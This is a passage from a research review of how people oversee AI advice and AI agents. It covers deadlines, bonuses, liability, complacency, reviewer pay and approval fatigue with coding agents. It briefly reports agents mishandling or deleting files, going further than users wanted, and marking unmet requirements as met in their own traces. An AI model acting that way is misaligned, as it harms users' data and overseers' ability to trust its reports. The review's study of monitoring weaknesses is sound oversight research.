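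The researchers also made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this did not measurably affect how people treated the later ones. Workers who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate. But fewer than half the workers had answered the survey about their attitudes, and sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so this doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them better overseers.

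### Paying people to be right

Half of Beck's workers could also earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no measurable effect on accuracy. The workers may already have been trying hard, or may have thought they had little chance of winning it.

A reward for each correct answer is harder to dismiss as out of reach. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested such a reward in three of their five experiments, which involved 3,132 people in total. They measured whether people would admit that they didn't know, a response that most studies of oversight leave out. An overseer who can't tell whether an AI is right should be able to say so and pass the case to someone else.

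The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, which had no rewards, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 and 3 percent.

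The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Reward | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
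| Reminder at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With a reminder at each question, the reward made people who had AI say "I don't know" about six percentage points more often, which reversed only about a fifth of the drop the AI had caused. When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, the reward made them ask less often. They also got more answers right. The advice was the same with or without the reward, so they must have used it differently.

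Rewarded participants still would have earned more without the AI. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, those who had the AI got 16 percent of the questions right and about 76 percent wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, while rewarded participants without the AI lost about half a cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, rewarded participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without it. If the participants with AI really thought they were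 that likely to be right, they had good reason to answer. They were wrong to trust the AI on these questions, and rewarding people for accuracy does not give them information about when an AI is likely to be wrong.

Adding feedback to rewards does not seem to be enough to protect people from faulty AI advice. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people received both a reward and feedback on each question, and faulty advice still lowered their accuracy.

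All of Marcoccia's questions were about films, and the rewards were tiny. The researchers also tried several more advanced models, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People might be just as unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, but they would make fewer mistakes.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Professionals can lose much more than ten cents. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people relied less on automation when they were accountable for their accuracy. But a doctor's legal risk may depend on whether they agreed with the AI as well as whether they were right.

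*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and in the other, a lung cancer that killed the patient.

Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged a condition the radiologist did not find than when the AI had also found nothing. When the AI had flagged the condition, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7 percent in the cancer case. Bettelheim does not give the percentages for when the AI also found nothing, so we can't tell from these figures how large the difference was.

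In both cases the AI turned out to be right. In a hospital, many of the AI's flags are false alarms. If only one flagged scan in ten shows a real bleed, a radiologist who overrules a flag will usually be right, but the patients who sue will mostly be those whose bleeds the radiologist dismissed. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist.

Bernstein warns that fear of such verdicts could lead to defensive medicine, with radiologists ordering a further scan whenever the AI flags something, even when they are fairly sure that nothing is wrong. If jurors are more forgiving when the AI has missed the same condition, radiologists also have less legal reason to keep looking when the AI flags nothing.

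Both effects are plausible, but the experiment measured jurors' decisions in simulated trials, not what radiologists do, and there are few real precedents. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Such a law could make it safer for physicians to overrule an AI, but also to follow one without checking. Bernstein's group found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but doctors need time to do that.

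### Which pressures have evidence behind them

Large randomised experiments provide fairly strong evidence that small burdens and rewards change how people treat AI advice. Extra typing made people miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Bad advice made people less accurate, and payment restored only part of the lost accuracy.

Deadlines probably give an AI's answer more weight in some tasks. It is still an assumption that they make overseers accept more of its errors, since neither the pathologists nor the people who matched faces did so to a statistically significant degree. Both groups gave up right answers even when they had more time, so a slower pace alone probably won't solve the problem.

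The countdowns in these experiments also imitate a busy workplace poorly. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists are usually short of time because many samples are waiting. They can decide which cases to hurry and which to examine closely. A ten-second limit on each image removes that choice. To learn how workload affects oversight, researchers would have to vary the number of cases in a shift and plant errors among them. To learn how liability affects it, they would have to vary the legal risk that doctors believe they face and observe whether the doctors overrule the AI less often.

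## What happens as trust grows: repeated use and failing systems

A countdown or a bonus can change how carefully someone checks a single answer, but trust builds over weeks or months in which a system is usually right and checking it usually turns up nothing. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that people who become complacent in this way miss more failures.

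### Reliability that never varied

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment. Twenty-four adults each spent two hours on a computer flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while automation monitored four gauges. A gauge strayed from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes, and the automation usually corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

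For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes for half of them, and nine for the other half. For the remaining participants, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The automation missed an average of 4.5 faults every ten minutes in both the constant and switching groups. The researchers asked everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

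In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. After that, people whose automation varied caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after 40 minutes they were catching over 80 percent. The rate stayed low among people with constant automation. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, as if it had failed completely. People with constant automation then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

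Both groups had watched the gauges about equally well before the automation took over. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so neither group was simply putting more effort into those tasks. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes watched the gauges no better than people whose automation missed two, although these subgroups were small. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

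The 1993 paper also found that when watching the gauges was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This fits Parasuraman's later view of complacency as attention shifting to the tasks that aren't automated. The researchers suspected that complacency would do harm with automation that is at least 99 percent reliable, but the most reliable automation they tested missed one fault in eight.

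### A diagnostic AI that got steadily worse

In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 to 58 percent as the AI's own accuracy fell from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the AI was working well, participants fell short of the first standard, scoring 81 percent to the AI's 90. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

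Participants scored 58 percent in the last block, which means they accepted the AI's wrong answer on 42 percent of the recordings. Since there were only two answers to choose from, anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by choosing the opposite each time. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, whereas chance alone would give about 16, so some participants overruled the AI much more readily than others. Professional experience did not explain the results.

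Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

The physicians seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in that first answer had fallen significantly by the third block, although their unassisted accuracy had not. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block, and even then it had dropped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

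A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a physician classifies 80 percent of recordings correctly and makes errors independently of the AI. They would disagree with it on average on 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last ten. Without learning the right answers, the physician sees only that disagreements have become more common, which could mean that either the physician or the AI has got worse. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate. If that were still true, the AI would be right in 86 percent of disagreements, so a physician who disagreed with it once or twice would have good reason to doubt their own answer. But they would expect to disagree with such an AI only about twice in every ten recordings, so eight disagreements should have made them suspect the AI.

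In the last block, participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer (cognitive forcing) scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the answer first. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but by a rough calculation, the gap in the last block could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in favor of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial gives no sign that judging first protects people from a failing system, and only weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

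Besides the mismatched pictures in the last block, other features of the trial limit what it can show about hospitals. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. The participants also could not see the patient's other symptoms or test results, which might have exposed some errors. On the other hand, a real malfunction may be subtler than a fall to zero, and a busy doctor has less attention to spare for it.

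### Beliefs that survived the outcomes

Physicians might do better if they saw what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people from an online survey platform who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

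The AI's classification of patients had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

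| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels in their treatment decisions and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability significantly affected whom they treated.

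Following the AI also changed the evidence the doctors saw. At the average treatment rates with the working drug, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. The first group did better only because the doctors treated more of them, but someone who counted only recoveries would think the AI had been right. In hospitals, too, an AI's classification can appear correct because staff acted on it.

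It is less clear that the doctors reasoned badly. With the working drug, an average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Recovery rates in groups of this size could easily differ by up to 28 points by chance, so a doctor who began by trusting the AI could reasonably still believe in the 18.5-point gap between the average ratings. The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. An average doctor saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which is enough to rule out an effect anywhere near those ratings. But both ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some doctors may have reported that figure without comparing it with the rate for untreated patients.

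Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been sensible to defer to the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors had no knowledge of the disease with which to question the labels. The researchers also did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Every patient came with an AI label, so the experiments cannot show whether doctors would have trusted a label from another source less, or how many would have believed in the useless drug without any labels.

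### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

The participants in these experiments had to work out for themselves that the AI was unreliable. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, examined what people do when they know an AI's accuracy from the start. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual hourly rates. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview for a software job, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

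Recruiters worked either without AI or with recommendations from an AI that was always right, about 85 percent accurate or about 75 percent accurate. They first practiced on four applications without AI and eight in their assigned condition, with feedback on all twelve. They then evaluated the 32 applications that counted, with no feedback.

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent longer on each application, clicked through more of it and followed the AI's recommendations less often than those with the 85 percent AI. They were also more accurate on average. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not for the decisions alone. The less accurate AI may therefore have made recruiters more confident when they were right, or less confident when they were wrong, without improving many of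 their decisions. The comparison also includes only 81 recruiters, because Dell'Acqua excluded those who failed an attention check.

Some later accounts overstate the finding. Recruiters with either imperfect AI did better on average than those without one, and those with the perfect AI did best. But a popular book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration* says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the advantage of the 75 percent AI over the 85 percent one "clear and striking", which also overstates it. The evidence that a better AI reduced effort is stronger, at least for time spent.

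More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the 75 percent AI's advantage. They were more inclined to go against the AI's recommendations, which helped when the AI was often wrong. With the perfect AI, this made them less accurate than inexperienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua's paper includes a model of why a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and examining an application properly always reveals the right answer but takes 0.2 in effort, so examining it is worth 0.8 overall. Following an AI that is right 75 percent of the time is worth 0.75, so the recruiter examines every application and gets them all right. Following one that is right 85 percent of the time is worth 0.85, so the recruiter examines none and gets 85 percent right. The recruiter is better off with the better AI, but the employer gets worse decisions.

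The model assumes that careful examination always leads to the right answer. If it did so only 90 percent of the time, it would be worth 0.7, and the recruiter would do better to follow even the AI that is right 75 percent of the time.

### When it makes sense to skip a check

The recruiters' behaviour fits Moray's argument that people should check a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Checking an output is worthwhile when

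*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs $20 and catches half of all errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check prevents an average loss of $50, so it is worth doing. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only $5, so it is cheaper to accept the errors. Checking breaks even when the AI is wrong 4 percent of the time.

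Checking is less worthwhile if overseers sometimes make correct outputs wrong. If they did this to 5 percent of correct outputs, at a cost of $1,000 each, checking would not pay even with the AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, because the new errors would add $45 per output to the $20 cost of the check.

But *p* varies between outputs. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and eight of them are among 80 outputs of a kind that people can recognise. The error rate is 10 percent among those 80 and about 0.2 percent among the rest, so checking is worth the effort for the 80 but not for the others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people do put in less effort when an AI's prediction is confident. The best policy it identified was to let the AI decide those cases alone and leave the uncertain ones to people. This is safe only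 while the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a malfunction could change that.

The answer also depends on whose loss *L* is. A missed error may harm a hospital or its patients far more than it harms the reviewer who signed the report, but the reviewer does most of the checking. Skipping a check can then make sense for the reviewer even though the hospital would want it done.

### Why attention costs more as the AI improves

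Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied how a firm could pay reviewers enough to keep checking an AI's work. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Bastani and Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version of the argument. The firm can see whether the final output is right, but not how hard the reviewer works. If it pays a bonus for every right output, a reviewer who does nothing still collects the bonus whenever the AI is right, so effort earns extra money only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer catches the error. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least *c* / (*p* × *d*), where *c* is the cost of checking,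 *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, and *d* is the probability that a reviewer who checks catches the error.

In the earlier example, a check costs the reviewer $20 of effort and catches half of all errors. With those figures, the payments would be as follows.

| AI wrong | Average loss a check prevents | Bonus needed per right output | Average pay per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 | $80 | $60 |
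| 10% | $50 | $400 | $380 |
| 1% | $5 | $4,000 | $3,980 |

When the AI is wrong half the time, the firm gains by paying people to check its work. When it is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check is still worth more than the effort it takes, but a bonus large enough to motivate checking would cost the firm far more than the checking saves. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had earlier described a model in which a firm that needs a person's effort invests less in making its AI reliable.

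Yin and colleagues prove that under any bonus scheme that depends only on whether outputs are right, including random audits and comparisons between reviewers, the necessary pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A firm that could fine reviewers for missed errors could recover much of the money, but few people would take a job where one unlucky miss could cost them thousands of dollars.

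Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If 5 percent of outputs contain planted errors and a careful reviewer catches half of them, a bonus of $800 per catch would earn that reviewer an average of $20 per output, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. That would make it worthwhile to do a check that costs the reviewer $20. A reviewer who did nothing would earn no bonuses. This works in theory if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary outputs and don't mind that their pay depends heavily on luck.

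### Where the rational account fails

These models assume that reviewers know roughly how accurate the AI is and respond to what they would gain by checking. Neither assumption holds reliably. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues did not measurably improve accuracy, and many professionals check carefully without being paid for each error they find. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy, which should have made them check more, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

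The flight simulation results are also hard to explain as people weighing the effort of monitoring against its benefits. People whose automation missed seven of 16 faults had much more reason to watch the gauges than people whose automation missed two, but did not measurably watch them better. When the automation stopped working altogether, people who were used to constant reliability still caught fewer faults than the others. They seem to have formed a habit early and changed it too little when conditions changed.

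A falling *d* can mislead people too. If reviewers lose skill while relying on the AI, their checks catch fewer errors and seem less worthwhile. They may then check even less, although the organisation would be better off restoring their skill.

The most serious failure occurs when *p* changes and nobody notices, as with most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Those physicians at least classified every recording themselves, so a reviewer who has stopped checking has even less evidence of a change. Suppose an AI is wrong 1 percent of the time and the reviewer sensibly accepts all of its outputs. If an update raises the error rate to 10 percent, each check would save an average of $30 after its cost, but the reviewer has no reason to start checking until an error causes visible harm. Checking one output in 20 at random would cost an average of only $1 per output. But a reviewer who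 catches half of the errors they check would need an average of about 400 outputs after the update to catch one, and a single caught error would not prove that the AI had got worse.

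## People checking the work of AI agents: laboratory studies and usage records

The recruiters and physicians in these experiments judged one recommendation at a time. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a billing system has much more to judge. The agent might read thirty files, run a dozen commands, change five files and then report that the bug is fixed. The programmer can approve each command before it runs, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the result. Each catches different problems. A review of the finished code might reveal a wrong calculation, but not that the agent deleted a backup or sent a password to another computer.

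Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did some of their oversight before the agent started, by listing files it must never delete, agreeing on a plan with it or breaking a large job into pieces small enough to test. But they talked most about reviewing the result, which one compared to reading somebody else's handwriting. Whenever the agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to reread all the code, because the correction might have changed something else.

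### Where the programmers' checks broke down

The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also reviewed code that looked finished. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and were usually confident even when they had missed one. The researchers traced what the programmers did in each of the 71 tasks to find where the checking had failed.

In the hardest task, the agent had to write a function that merged classes whose times overlapped in the same room. Its code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 would become a single class from 9 to 11. Rerunning the supplied example would probably not reveal this error. Testing two classes in different rooms would be sensible but would check a different requirement. To find and fix the error, the programmer had to think of back-to-back classes, test a pair, recognise that one long class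 was the wrong result and correct the comparison in the code.

Only one of the 12 participants who faced this defect fixed it, though the group spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task. On the task with the ignored refunds, nine of 12 succeeded, and the average time was 6.1 minutes. Extra time evidently did little to help people who had not thought of the right test.

| How the checking ended | Tasks |
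|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for any particular risk | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. Some asked the agent to check its own code, so the system that had made the mistake also decided what to check. Five failures resemble a pattern Manzey described, in which people look at contrary evidence without absorbing it. Requiring programmers to do some extra checking would change little, since they nearly always did some already.

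Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to check beyond the minimum in the second half. The clearest improvement was in recognising defects: when participants had produced evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first half and 19 of 20 in the second. Practice and participants' suspicion of the researchers could both have contributed to the improvement.

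Self-described beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill was statistically significant (p = 0.041). People who often gave AI agents long tasks were no better at catching defects than people who seldom did. Both findings would make sense if catching defects depends on knowing how code might fail, which people learn by programming rather than by delegating.

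The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. One participant said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." People can use an agent to produce code that they could not have written themselves, so they may be unable to judge it.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. One stopped checking after seeing the system do a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers therefore looked at what participants did after the agent's code visibly failed.

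Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect.

But the 9 percent result comes from only six people. Each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both halves, so the same six people faced the gap both times, and they may have been worse at finding defects. The drop also seems too large to be only extra care wearing off, because the rate should then have returned to about 39 percent, the rate for participants whose silent defect came before the visible failure in each half. Extra vigilance after a failure is plausible, but this experiment can't show how long it lasts.

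### Reading an agent's account of its own work

Agents usually produce a *trace*, a record of the steps they took and the reasons they gave for them. A trace could help an overseer find mistakes that aren't visible in the finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that found information and carried out errands in a web browser.

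In one study, participants ran several jobs at once with an AI agent. One job was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed this only three times, and those who did still did not arrive at the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

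Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the list. This ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the summaries and each percentage comes from about two dozen judgments. When explaining why they had accepted wrong answers, many participants wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart makes the plan easier to see than that kind of error.

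For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed whether the agent had met each requirement on the list and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged answers with the new interface and with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
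| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made two more correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, but they did not catch more errors. The detailed results imply that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

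People were faster with the new interface and more confident when they were wrong, but no better at catching errors. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. With 12 participants, the study cannot rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the plausible range for the time saving includes zero. But a company that asked its staff which interface helped them more would probably choose the new one, and its staff might then miss just as many errors while being less likely to doubt their judgments.

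### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, while many programmers have now used agents for a year. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to compare the habits of new and experienced users. By default at the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could have all actions approved automatically. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The most experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages.

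These figures could show oversight eroding. The more people used the agent, the more often they gave up the chance to stop an action before it happened, and they still let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The pattern was similar for customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, where a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones, which one might want to supervise more.

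Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had merely stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Correcting mistakes later is often good enough, because programmers can test code and undo most changes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

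But the interruption rate is a poor measure of the share of errors people catch. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 percent of a beginner's turns and 20 percent of an expert's, because the expert gives it harder work. If the beginner interrupts 5 percent of turns and the expert 9 percent, then even if every interruption caught an error, the beginner would catch half of the errors and the expert 45 percent. Many interruptions are also not responses to errors. In Anthropic's analysis, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes people wanted to take the next step themselves.

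Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might explain the rise in interruptions, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are heavy users who may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, which may also explain part of the difference between them and beginners.

Other studies give little support to the idea that people replace approval with close monitoring. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work, and mostly skimmed the trace when they did look at it. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they may have had little reason to watch.

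*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 percent said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. The survey also examined whether developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with other checks. The researchers compared freedom in 11 kinds of work with how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more freedom also approved more actions without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between freedom and safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, showed a relationship. The answers are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how many errors developers caught. Still, if experienced users had moved their effort from approving actions to other safeguards, these comparisons should have shown some sign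 of it.

A change of strategy probably explains part of Anthropic's data, because weaker oversight alone does not explain the additional interruptions. How well the new strategy works compared with the old one depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the file, but a user who sees that it has just published a confidential document is too late to prevent the disclosure. To compare the strategies, researchers would have to plant errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and measure how many each group stopped in time.

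### Approval fatigue

The case for approving every step also depends on people reading what they approve, but approval fatigue can make them stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of approval requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer should approve 97. Users did reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does. A record of clicks cannot show why users approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

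Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The command would not actually run. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

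The decline fits approval fatigue, but the published account does not report whether the number of requests each tester saw before the dangerous one was randomly assigned. If it was not, people who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. The account also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3 percent of these early on and 0.5 percent later, their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones stayed about the same, and they only became more reluctant to refuse. If they kept refusing 3 percent, they had almost lost that ability. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the practice environment, so programmers might do better when their own files could be lost.

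Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with an automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). People refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so adding their approval would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for many customers. The company was evaluating its own product, and planted commands that are clearly dangerous may be easier to detect than real mistakes. In an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

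Many requests give people too little information to judge, which adds to the problem of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, so even an alert programmer cannot tell from the request alone whether it is safe.

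In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careless approval was more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 percent) than among those who had not (43 percent). Knowing about the danger may not cause carelessness, since people who use agents in riskier ways may hear of more problems. But the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is hard to argue that warnings about incidents would be enough to prevent careless approval.

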